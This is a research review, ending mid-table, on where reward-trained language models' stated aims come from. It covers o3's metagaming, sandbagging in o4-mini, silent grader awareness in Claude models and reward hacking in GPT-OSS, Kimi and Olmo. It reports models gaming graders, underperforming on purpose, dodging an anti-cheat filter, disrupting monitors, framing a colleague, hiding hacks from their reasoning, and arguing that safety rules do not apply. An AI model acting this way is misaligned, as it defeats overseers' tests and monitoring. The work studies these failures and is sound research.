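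Imitation alone does not easily explain this shift in meaning, because a model that only imitated human writing would be expected to use words in roughly their usual senses. The shift occurred while the model was learning from its own scored attempts. That timing doesn't show that the new meanings earned reward, since an unusual usage could spread because it happened to appear in attempts that scored well.

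In the five tests, however, the model used the word "Redwood" even more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. It almost certainly learned the name of Redwood Research, and its associations, from text rather than from reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning may have made it use the word more often.

### The missing villain

o3's talk of reward might have had the same kind of origin as the villainous talk of the models finetuned on insecure code, if training had rewarded cheating and so made the Assistant into a cheat. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for signs of this and found no trace in which the model took on a malicious persona, even when it was misbehaving. They also report that the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across all the training environments.

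A less dramatic character could still be responsible, such as an exam candidate or a competitive programmer who wonders what the hidden tests will check. Metagaming rose in alignment tests, engineering tasks and games, a wider range than an exam candidate's habits would suggest. But the study did not check whether o3 showed an exam candidate's other traits, so this explanation remains possible.

The low rate of hacking is also a problem for the reward explanation. If cheating had often been rewarded, training would have reinforced the thoughts about the grader that came with it. But cheating was seldom rewarded, so those thoughts must have become more common for some other reason. They may have helped the model with legitimate work, but the study doesn't establish this.

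### An instruction against a reward hint

The researchers at first assumed that the model was trying to work out whether a scenario was an evaluation or real. But it often identified an alignment test correctly, reasoned at length and then misbehaved anyway. OpenAI strengthened and weakened the internal pattern that was supposed to distinguish evaluation from real use, with mixed results. In some tests, either change removed the misbehaviour. The model's behaviour did not seem to depend on the difference between a test and real use.

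*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test in which the user asks for an even number, but a hint elsewhere in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn reward. A checkpoint from late in o3's reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than either an early checkpoint or the released o3.

The prompt mentions reward, so at least part of any aim the model states comes from the prompt. But all three versions of the model received the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the difference between them. The researchers changed the prompt in several ways to look for another explanation.

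| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Call the reward a "score" or "grade" | The model followed the hint increasingly often over training |
| Call it a "cost" or "loss" | The model did not follow the hint |
| Reword the instructions | The rates changed considerably, but the late checkpoint's stayed the highest |
| Write the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language notorious for being hard to read | The late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it |
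| State that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted | The late checkpoint still followed it some of the time |
| State that a given percentage of answers must be checked | This had some effect, but the model sometimes followed the hint even when it was almost certain to be caught |
| State that a human will read the reasoning behind any violation | The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time |

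Renaming the field helps rule out one explanation based on imitation. In stories, a conspicuous detail usually turns out to matter, so a model that had learned from stories might use any hint it was given. If so, it would also have followed hints about costs, which it didn't. The control is imperfect because the model also ignored the hint when the field was called "evaluation", a word that needn't imply anything bad.

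The late checkpoint may have behaved as it did partly because it had become less obedient. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* found that the late checkpoint did worse than the early one on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following that doesn't involve graders. A model that follows instructions less reliably will more often fail to give an even number when asked. But this wouldn't by itself explain why the word "reward" caused it to disobey when "cost" didn't.

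The ranking of the two checkpoints also varies between tests of this sort. The follow-up used five, including a version of the even-and-odd task. The early checkpoint showed more reward-seeking on two, the late checkpoint showed more on two, and they tied on the fifth. The toy environment is good evidence that a reward hint could override an instruction in the late model, but weaker evidence that reward-seeking increased in general.

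### Confused, reward-seeking or unreadable

In the toy environment, the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when explicitly told in the prompt that nobody wanted it to, which counts against simple confusion. Any single trace might still suggest confusion, because the model had received conflicting signals about what to do. In other tests, it sometimes reasoned that the developers wanted to see it being "cunning", and a model that believes this could be trying to do as it is told.

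The dispute over whether crude hacks reveal a terminal reward-seeker was about this environment. Schoen argued from the model's reasoning traces that nobody could tell. In some traces, the model persuaded itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers intended the hack. After the warning about human review, for example, it suggested that the dataset was too large for anyone to check and that the warning was meant to scare it. In other traces, no reader could follow its reasoning to a conclusion.

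The reasoning about review at least shows that the model had understood the threat. Reading the trace can't settle whether the model followed the hint because it believed the threat was empty, or came to believe this because it was already inclined to follow the hint. The later experiments changed what the o3 checkpoints believed about their grader in an attempt to get around this problem.

### Extra capability training for o4-mini

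In an experiment with a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, OpenAI and Apollo reversed the order of training. They first trained the model against scheming by teaching it to read and reason about a set of honesty rules before acting. Its rate of covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information, fell from 8.7 to 0.3 percent. They then gave the model more capability training and tested it again.

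In the sandbagging test, the model deliberately underperformed in none of 600 attempts before the additional training and in 14 of 600 afterwards. If the two versions had been equally likely to underperform, the chance of all 14 cases coming from the later one would have been about 1 in 16,000.

The researchers also had a language model classify the transcripts for "reward process sycophancy", their term for reasoning about an evaluation's purpose and grading criteria in order to do well on it. Its frequency rose by 12.17 percentage points in the sandbagging test. The average rise across all tests was smaller but still statistically significant.

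The model did not cite the honesty rules in any of the 14 transcripts. In many of them, it seems to have concluded that the developers wanted a low score, so it deliberately scored low. The traces suggest that it was trying to pass the test, whatever the test measured, and guessed wrong about how. The test was meant to reveal whether a model wanted to be released, so anyone who saw only the low scores might have inferred that this one did.

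The researchers left this analysis out of their final paper because they lacked time to validate it as rigorously as they wanted. They thought reasoning about grading was probably only part of the explanation. The result still adds to the o3 study because it indicates that such reasoning can increase even in a model that has already had safety training.

### What changed before o3's release

After the period of training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, o3 went through safety training and was released. They compared the late checkpoint with the released model on three of the tests.

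| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | Fell from 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | Rose from 1.7% to 10.8% |

Safety training did not remove metagaming altogether. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this reasoning may survive because it is also useful in safety training. When a model guesses wrong about what the grader rewards, it may learn a small correction to that guess more easily than a new reason for acting well.

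The log falsification result may be a real success. The released model might report the readings honestly because it has learned to follow rules about honesty and no longer needs to consider who is checking. But it might also have learned to leave that consideration out of its trace. Suppose that in safety training, attempts that mention the grader tend to be dishonest and score badly. Training would then make both the dishonesty and the mentions of the grader less likely. If internal activity representing the grader still guides the answer, the model can learn to behave well in the test without giving the reason in its trace.

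Both possibilities would produce low figures in both columns. OpenAI had already raised the same problem about training against scheming, since it is hard to distinguish a model that has stopped scheming from one that has learned to hide it. It also had evidence that remarks about evaluation can affect what a model does, because covert behaviour increased when researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they inserted them. Some of the good behaviour therefore depended on the model's belief that it was in a test. If the remarks disappeared but the belief remained, that dependence would be much harder to detect.

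In the sandbagging test, the released o3 did more metagaming and misbehaved more often than the late checkpoint. It seemed to misbehave at least partly because of the consequences for its release or its capabilities, and it kept doing so when the researchers varied the test in many ways. o4-mini had also underperformed in this test, but apparently because it misread what the developers wanted. Two models can therefore get the same low score for what appear, from their traces, to be different reasons.

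Researchers also disagreed about removal in the toy environment. The released o3 followed the reward hint less often than the late checkpoint did. One researcher thought the reasons were probably mostly good, since OpenAI was unlikely to have trained it on such an odd task. Schoen replied that o3 still hacked rewards in ordinary use. He was confident that it often ignored the hint because it recognised an alignment test, which it discussed at length in its traces. He had not yet checked this by altering those traces to see whether the answer changed.

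Metagaming also occurs outside tests, though rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of a sample of ChatGPT's responses to the public. The two figures aren't comparable because they come from different models and count different units. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use.

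### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders in its models' internal activity as well as in their reasoning traces, which is one way to investigate whether a model that doesn't mention graders is still thinking about them. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section on grader awareness that the model did not put into words during training.

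The findings for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 followed in May and June, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* summarises both. Early in its training, Opus 4.8 speculated in its traces about what a grader would check and adjusted its output accordingly. A monitor of its internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic did not think this had led to more outward misbehaviour.

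Anthropic studied Fable 5 with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and found that the model represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to hack. This distinction became stronger over training, and the model also reasoned more about graders without writing that reasoning out.

Digital Applied (2026), in a summary of the Fable 5 card, reports that the model was silently aware of being graded in about 24 percent of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of hacking. In 6 percent, it was actively exploiting the grader. In real use, the rate of awareness was about 3 percent. The 24 percent comes from environments where one would most expect such awareness, so it doesn't show that the rate rose from Opus 4.8's 5 percent. According to the same summary, the awareness affected how Fable 5 presented its work, for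 example by adding caveats, but not the code itself.

Anthropic suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that thinking about the grader helps a model score well, and the o3 study has no comparable evidence. But suppression might have disrupted other things the model needed for its work, which could account for some of the lost reward. The suppressed representation was also active without appearing in words, so the result is more relevant to why a model might think about graders than to why it would state an aim of pleasing them.

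The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model had no new concerning alignment properties. This finding covers alignment as a whole and compares the model with Fable 5, so it doesn't rule out that Opus 5 silently kept track of its grader as much as Fable 5 did.

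## What reward-trained models say when asked about their goals

Anthropic had to examine Fable 5's internal activity to find thoughts about graders that the model never wrote down. Asking a model what it wants would be much easier, but it only helps if a disposition learned from reward also changes how the model describes itself. Yudelson and Ivanov come closest to testing this directly in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks where cheating was rewarded, and compared what the models did with what they said about their goals and character.

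### Cheating learned from reward alone

The models were GPT-OSS 120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In most earlier experiments of this kind, researchers told the model which hacks were available, either in its prompt or through synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on invented articles that present something as true. Yudelson and Ivanov did neither, so the models had to find the hacks while attempting the tasks.

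The researchers wanted hacking to take some thought, so they built environments in which no single trick was supposed to work every time. In one, every test was a command that returned exit code 0 if the program passed, but the tests otherwise had little in common. A model could overwrite only some of the test files and could only sometimes find the expected output. GPT-OSS got around this by replacing bash, the program that ran the commands, with a dummy that always returned 0.

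Both models learned to hack reliably, and they also hacked on tasks they had not trained on. They attempted hacks much more often than the untrained models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task; in a chess game set up by Palisade Research; and on School of Reward Hacks, which includes writing tasks with silly scoring rules, such as scoring a thank-you note by how often it uses phrases like "grateful". In another new environment, a model could speed up its calculations by taking more processors than it was allowed. Hacking there rose steadily over training, but the rise came mostly from models doing the long calculations in advance and reusing the results, a trick Yudelson and Ivanov had not expected.

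The spread was limited in a maze task, where a model could find the reward function by looking through the files. The trained models exploited the function successfully when they found it, but they often didn't search the files. They generally tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped, even if it had failed.

### "Let's cheat" and unchanged answers

In most attempts where GPT-OSS hacked, it reasoned about the problem, wrote something like "but we can cheat", and then reasoned at length about how. In the attempts that Yudelson and Ivanov saw, Kimi never wrote that it was going to cheat, even when the hack took planning. In one case, it split a forbidden word into "import" and "lib" to get past a filter meant to stop cheating.

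So rewarding a model for hacking does not by itself make it say that it aims to hack. GPT-OSS may have been more likely than Kimi to comment on its own plans. Kimi's training also went less well, so the two cases aren't a clean comparison.

Yudelson and Ivanov then gave both models the questions that Betley and colleagues had used to detect emergent misalignment after finetuning on insecure code. The rate of misaligned answers stayed around 1 percent. They also found no sign of change on questions about goals or about whether reward hacking is bad. An automated auditing tool detected no significant difference between the trained and untrained GPT-OSS. Scores were near zero on tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitoring system, as it had before the training.

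The researchers also tried to provoke a change in the model's character by adding a prompt partway through training that said reward hacking was evil and that the model must never do it. The persona selection model would predict broader misbehaviour if each rewarded hack then counted as evidence that the Assistant was defiant. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, the model never mentioned the instruction in the transcripts, and its results on the misalignment tests barely changed.

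The attempts that the grader scored therefore included a stated aim of cheating, but GPT-OSS's answers about its goals, which the grader never scored, contained no sign of a new aim.

### A toolkit or a drive

Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a toolkit of hacks and a slight inclination to use them. A general drive for reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever a score could be gamed, but the models gained mostly on tasks that resembled the training or had obvious scoring rules. If they are right, the answers about goals may have stayed the same because there was no new goal to report. But a model with a drive it couldn't describe would give the same answers, so the evidence for a toolkit comes from how the models behaved.

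The training may also have been too weak to produce anything more general. Nearly all the tasks were software engineering, and a small penalty for long attempts may have discouraged the models from exploring. GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens near the end of its run. Yudelson and Ivanov discarded that part of the run but warn that the underlying problem could have affected earlier checkpoints. They think their result provides almost no evidence about whether hacking will lead to dangerous dispositions in future models.

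They consider several explanations for the lack of wider misalignment. Both models are capable of it, since they became broadly misaligned when finetuned on bad examples. The variety of hacks may have mattered, because a model that learns one trick might come to treat itself as "a reward hacker", while a model that learns many just has many tricks. They admit that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results. They also suspect that their training settings and the absence of documents about hacking played a part.

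Readers added other possibilities. One said several people had privately tried to produce wider misalignment by rewarding hacks, but had failed and published nothing, which would make the published successes look more typical than they are. Another thought Claude models might have a more consistent character than other models, so a change in one setting spreads further. A reader who had worked on OpenAI's metagaming study reported that its model often seemed to inoculate itself when it misbehaved. If a model reasons that the developers want the hack, rewarding the hack need not favour a malicious Assistant.

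In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found a similar result when they trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS 20b, on some of the same environments. The model's rate of hacking on one version of ImpossibleBench rose from 3 to 38 percent, but egregious emergent misalignment stayed near zero. However, the model took harmful actions slightly more often in a separate test that gave it a job and a motive to misbehave.

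### The British reproduction

Anthropic had reported strong, broad misalignment in models that learned to hack after training on documents about hacks, and some misalignment in models that only had hints in their prompts. Anthropic's models and training environments are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on programming contest problems with three built-in hacks, one of which was to end the program before the tests could run.

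In the prompted version, the instructions described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack anyway. In the document version, the prompts contained no hints, but the models had trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the hacks. Only the Olmo models learned to hack in this version.

Wider misalignment was low and inconsistent. In the four worst prompted runs, the rate of misaligned responses averaged between 4.0 and 6.4 percent across six tests. The table gives results for the document runs that learned to hack. In the first two tests shown, the model answers questions, and in the other two it has an opportunity to misbehave.

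| Run | Average of six tests | Betley's questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from one scenario. When asked questions, the first Olmo 7B model gave a few bad answers, but it framed a colleague in about two thirds of attempts. Some of that may be unrelated to hacking, because a copy of Olmo 7B trained on the same tasks with the hacks disabled also became slightly more misaligned. Olmo 32B showed a clearer increase over its own copy trained with the hacks disabled.

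The team also found that, with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, Olmo more often reasoned as though it were solving the problem honestly, without mentioning the hack it then submitted. It did this even though its instructions were to keep its reasoning faithful to its answer.

The formula for ideal training with a penalty suggests one possible reason. An open hack and a silent hack earn the same reward, so the reward factor cancels when we compare them:

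$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{open hack}\mid x)}{\pi^*(\text{silent hack}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{open hack}\mid x)}{\pi_0(\text{silent hack}\mid x)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting model hacks silently in one attempt in a thousand and openly in one in ten thousand. Ideal training with the penalty would make both far more common but keep the ratio at ten silent hacks to every open one. Without the penalty, the ratio could drift towards whichever kind of hack the model happened to practise first. A starting model that usually announced its hacks would keep doing so under the same penalty.

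Golechha and colleagues suggest that silent hacks are more often memorised, which might explain why wider misalignment was less common with the penalty. They caution that they ran only two such comparisons and did not repeat them with different random seeds. The pattern also doesn't hold throughout their results. Two of the worst prompted runs, both using Olmo 7B, had nearly the same average misalignment with the penalty (4.3 percent) as without it (4.0 percent). A penalty can't explain Kimi's silence, because Yudelson and Ivanov didn't use one.

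### Character from text and habit from reward

These experiments suggest that models learn the bad character from text and the habit of hacking from reward. The contrast is clearest in GPT-OSS 120b. Golechha and colleagues found that training it on documents about reward hacking made it more misaligned before it had received any reward. When Yudelson and Ivanov trained it with rewards but no documents, it hacked often but showed no measurable change of character. The documents might teach a model that hacking is a single trait that bad AIs have. When the model later earns reward for hacking, training would then favour acting like a bad AI. A model that finds the hacks by itself may never connect them with a kind of character.

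The evidence falls well short of proof. The two teams used different tasks, training settings and judges, and the documents made no significant difference to Olmo 7B or GPT-OSS 20b before reward training. When Golechha's team accidentally combined the documents with prompt hints, GPT-OSS 120b learned to hack but became less misaligned. Anthropic's result with prompt hints alone also shows that documents aren't necessary. A prompt describing the hacks is also text and might evoke the same character, but Yudelson and Ivanov's prompt had no such effect even though it called hacking evil.

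*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), by Jose and Stastny, is harder to reconcile with the idea that text alone determines a model's character. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved AI. If the idea were right, this model should have been able to hack and remain harmless, but it still became more misaligned when it learned to hack through reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on code is an unlikely explanation, because the control models were trained on a version of the tasks without the vulnerabilities. Either the documents failed to change what the model had already learned about cheats, or the reward contributed to the change of character.

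A better test would train three copies of one model on the same hackable tasks: one after training on documents about hacks, one with hints in the prompt, and one with neither. If wider misalignment still differed with the documents or hints, differences between laboratories could no longer explain that difference.

### Whether models can describe what they have learned

A model may give unchanged answers about itself because it cannot detect what training has done. Betley and colleagues found evidence against this explanation in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025). They finetuned models on examples of a behaviour without naming it, and the models could then describe the behaviour.

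In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments. They finetuned one model to choose gambles over smaller but certain rewards, then asked whether it preferred risk or safety. All of its responses counted as accurate self-descriptions. A model finetuned to write insecure code described itself correctly in up to 85 percent of responses. A third model, trained to manoeuvre a person into saying a secret word, described itself correctly in 56 to 72 percent of responses, depending on the word and the training method.

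These models may not have been examining themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity reproduced nearly the whole effect. A constant push towards risk could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk", so the answer would be true without the model examining its choices. The patterns for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, which is also evidence against a general ability to observe oneself.

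Models' self-descriptions and behaviour do not always change together, either. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes experiments that strengthened internal patterns in models. Strengthening patterns derived from descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk changed the models' self-reports in 31 of 40 comparisons and their behaviour in none of 40. Strengthening patterns derived from a model's own choices changed its behaviour but barely affected its self-reports. If reward works like the second kind of pattern, it could change a model's behaviour considerably before the model described itself any differently.

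Some self-descriptions do change as training changes the model's behaviour. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), researchers trained a model to switch to French when the prompt contained a trigger, and tested checkpoints during training. The rate at which the model reported this behaviour stayed near zero until it had learned to switch, then rose above 50 percent. If the model were just repeating its training data, the reports should have appeared as soon as it saw the data.

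Models seem much worse at reporting their ordinary tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured twelve models' behaviour in nine evaluations, including reward hacking and lying under pressure, and asked each model to predict how often it would do such things in different conditions. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when models saw the exact test questions. But a model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. Larger models did not predict their own behaviour detectably better.

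*AgentHabit* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for everyday tasks. Fourteen models picked their own most common behaviour from a list 50.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for random choice. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with AI agents in general suggests caution here too, because a model could beat chance by knowing how assistants usually behave.

Betley's models had each just acquired one strong and unusual tendency, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about many smaller differences between situations. The hacking that Yudelson and Ivanov produced was also strong and new, so their models might be able to describe it. But the tests they list cover only goals, character and whether hacking is bad. They include nothing like "is the code you write vulnerable?", which the insecure-code models were asked. Their result is the closest to a test of self-description after reinforcement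 learning, but it doesn't show whether GPT-OSS would have admitted to cheating if asked.

### Reasons that follow the reward

A reward-trained model may also explain its behaviour incorrectly in its trace. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B in five settings. In one, the grader rewarded compliance with harmful requests. In others, it rewarded advice to choose a gamble, a safe option, an immediate payoff or a delayed one. The researchers then gave each model a system prompt with principles opposing what the grader had rewarded.

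As training went on, the models increasingly broke these principles and gave reasons for doing so. One reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and lead them to fight racism. Another was instructed to prefer long-term benefit but chose the immediate one, reasoning that it might not need the item in a year. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants.

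The models trained to prefer gambles and those trained to prefer safety both developed such arguments, each supporting the preference that had earned reward. This is good evidence that reward can influence the reasons a model states. Comparing differently rewarded copies would settle the question, but this isn't quite that comparison because each model also received the opposite set of principles at test time.

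Motivated reasoning can mislead a reader even when the trace is faithful. A model that reasons its way to breaking a rule may be writing down exactly the reasoning that led to its answer, whereas the Olmo models that reasoned honestly and then hacked had left the hack out of their traces. Howe and Carroll found cases where a small monitoring model caught a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. A stronger monitor was misled in at most 2 of about 60 examples. The experiments used one small model and were each run once, and another model rated how motivated the reasoning was. One of the researchers checked 50 of those ratings and agreed to within one point on a five-point scale in 46.

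Khursheed and colleagues found the same thing when the rules were part of the model's training. They used invented documents, example answers and rewards to teach GPT-OSS 20b a set of rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm. Then they rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. It eventually answered about as often as a copy that had never learned the rules. In 92 percent of its harmful answers, the model argued in its reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The other copy argued this way in 34 percent of its harmful answers and often offered no justification. Reward produced the harmful answers in both copies, and learning the rules made the first more likely to argue that they did not apply.

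The researchers also varied the reason for the rules. One version of the model learned that it should follow them because its constitution assigned them, and another because they served American interests. When asked to explain a choice between companies or between cheeses, the first cited its constitution and the second cited benefits to America. These stated reasons came from the text and made little difference to how well the rules held up against reward, since the two versions hacked about equally often after training on hackable tasks.

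### Reports, rationalisations and inherited phrases

A model's statement about its aims is a report if the disposition it describes helps to produce the statement. The model that learned to switch to French passes a reasonable test of this, because its reports appeared along with the behaviour. "Let's cheat" is probably also a report, but only of what GPT-OSS was about to do. It doesn't report a general wish to cheat, since the same model often overlooked easy chances to cheat in unfamiliar tasks. Researchers could check by deleting "Let's cheat" from the trace and seeing whether the cheating stopped.

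If a model's stated reason for a behaviour is a rationalisation, the behaviour should continue when that reason is removed. Khursheed and colleagues tested something close to this by reminding their models of the rules, both in the instructions and at the start of the reasoning. The models still gave harmful answers far more often than before the reward training, so the models' claim that the rules didn't apply was probably not their main reason for giving those answers.

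An inherited phrase comes from text about AI assistants or from an earlier stage of training, and the model would produce it whether or not it was true. Two signs of an inherited phrase are that other models say the same thing about themselves and that the statement stays the same after the model's behaviour has changed. Blandfort and Pawar saw a version of the second when they finetuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The finetuning changed that behaviour, so the models' new self-descriptions partly described how they had behaved before.

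The unchanged answers of Yudelson and Ivanov's models seem to be repeated from earlier training, but they could also be true if the models learned only a set of tricks rather than new goals. A narrower question could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could train one copy of a model on hackable tasks and another on the same tasks with the hacks disabled, then ask both how often they edit a failing test to make it pass. If the copies behave differently but give the same answer, that answer is repeated from earlier training.

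## Experiments that separate prompt, text and reward

Suppose a model working on a program writes "I must pass the tests" in its reasoning trace. To find out why, a researcher can change one of the prompt, the training text and the reward, keep the other two fixed, and count how often the model still writes the sentence. Any of these changes may also alter something the researcher meant to keep fixed.

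| Change | Result if that source matters | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the mention of tests from the prompt | The sentence becomes rarer | The task may also have become vaguer |
| Paraphrase the mention | The sentence stays about as common, because the meaning is the same | The new wording may add a hint of its own |
| Reverse it, by telling the model to ignore the tests | The model states a different aim | The prompt still brings up tests |
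| Give the same prompt to the pretrained model | The sentence is already common | A pretrained model may need a different prompt before it writes a trace at all |
| Pretrain one model with the relevant text and another without it | The sentence is more common in the model that read the text | Filtering may remove other knowledge as well |
| Compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning | The sentence is more common afterwards | The later checkpoint has also had more practice and seen more prompts |
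| Repeat the reinforcement learning with a different grader | The two copies differ | The model may never discover how the graders differ |

### Changing the prompt or the text

Prompts are easy to change, but as the shutdown dispute showed, rewriting a few sentences can remove a behaviour without explaining why it occurred. It is safer to choose several versions of each change before looking at any results.

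Researchers can also reverse an instruction during training while keeping the reward the same, as Yudelson and Ivanov did with their prompt against hacking. After about 50 steps with the prompt, the model hacked slightly more often on ImpossibleBench than it had before, so the reward had a stronger effect than the prompt.

Changing the pretraining text costs much more. Tice and colleagues pretrained four models on data that differed in its text about AI, but few teams could afford to do this with a large model. Finetuning an existing model on extra documents is cheaper. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) sets out a design that compares such documents with a prompt. The model learns about the flaws in its testing environment either from the system prompt or from invented documents it is trained on before reinforcement learning. In both versions,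 a leaky evaluator provides the reward, and a strict evaluator checks the same programs without influencing training. The researchers also check whether the model's reasoning discloses its confirmed hacks. Since the reward is the same, any consistent difference in how often the models disclose a hack would have to come from how they learned about the flaws.

### Values in Olmo 3, stage by stage

Comparing training stages requires checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from each stage. The institute Ai2 publishes these for its model Olmo. It quotes Leon Bergen of the research company Goodfire, who says his team could change one component of the pipeline and compare the result with the official checkpoints.

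*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct model through its training. By "values" it means considerations that influence an answer, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. The test has 43,960 queries, each of which involves an implicit choice between two of 265 values. Another model compares Olmo's answer with 14 sample answers and marks how far it favours each of the two values, from 0 to 6. The value with the higher mark wins that query. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players. It gives every value $i$ a score $s_i$ such that

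$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

They ranked the values after pretraining, after finetuning on reasoning traces, after finetuning on ordinary instructions, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. The ranking changed most during instruction finetuning and preference training, and least during reinforcement learning. Values related to safety rose during instruction finetuning and fell again during preference training.

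The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning changed little because it used only rewards that a program could verify. That guess needs checking against the Instruct model's own task mix, since about a fifth of the prompts for Olmo 3's reasoning model were general chat. The result also covers only answers to users, so reinforcement learning may still have changed the aims that Olmo stated in reasoning traces, where rewards for passing tests would be most likely to have an effect.

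Changes in how often the model refuses also explain much of the movement in the ranking. For some values, the sample answers that favour them most are refusals, so a model that refuses more often will appear to hold all of those values more strongly. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter paper on the same work, found that most of the change during preference training came from Olmo refusing less. A count of "I must pass the tests" could have a similar problem, because if training makes traces longer, almost any sentence has more chances to appear.

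One of the Olmo experiments comes close to reversing a reward. Preference training uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The researchers trained one copy of the model on a set of pairs and another copy on the same prompts and responses with the labels swapped. The swapped labels, which favoured refusals, changed the model's values more than the original labels did. The researchers concluded that it was easier to make this model safer than to undo the safety it had already learned. If the labels alone determined the result, the two copies would have changed by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the effect of a reward also depends on the model being trained.

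*Value Drifts* (2025) used a similar method on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, taking checkpoints during finetuning and preference training to record when the models' stances on topics such as immigration changed.

Reinforcement learning can have a large effect when researchers measure something closer to what it rewards. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared three models before finetuning, after it, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with an exploitable grader. It measured apparent reward hacking on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen3-8B's rate was 0.03 after finetuning and 0.17 after reinforcement learning. Extra practice and new prompts could account for part of the rise, as in any comparison of training stages.

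### Repeating training with a different grader

Running the same training with two graders removes most of that uncertainty. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) describes such a comparison. In one run, a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family learned to hack unit tests. As training went on, it became more likely to deceive people about its tool use and to sabotage oversight. Both tendencies fell in a baseline run. More programming practice can't explain why they rose in one run and fell in the other. However, these are measures of conduct, and a model may misbehave more without stating a new goal.

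A flaw in the grader has no effect if the model never finds it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that none of the training runs the team could feasibly study produced a high rate of hacking. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak grader had missed. A researcher who compared those runs with runs under a sound grader might conclude that reward had no influence on what the model said, even though the two graders had rewarded nearly the same attempts.

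Random scores would be another useful control. If the score has nothing to do with the attempt, the advantages should cancel out over many groups and favour no particular sentence. But the usual limit on how far one update can change a token's probability may upset that balance. Suppose the limit is 20 percent in either direction. A token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while a token at 90 percent can't rise by 20 percent at all, so the limit never cuts off its gains. Both can fall by the full 20 percent. Over many updates, sentences that were already common might become more common even under random scores. Comparing the real grader with a random one would separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the update rule alone.

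The two runs must also share their other settings. For example, a difference in the penalty for drifting from the starting model could look like an effect of the reward, since Golechha and colleagues found that hacks the trace didn't mention were more common when the penalty was strong.

### When prompt and reward work together

Changing one source at a time can miss an effect that requires two of them. Suppose that researchers train one copy of a model with reward and leave another without it, then give both copies prompts that do or don't mention tests. In this invented example, the models write "I must pass the tests" at these rates:

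| | Prompt doesn't mention tests | Prompt mentions tests |
|---|---|---|
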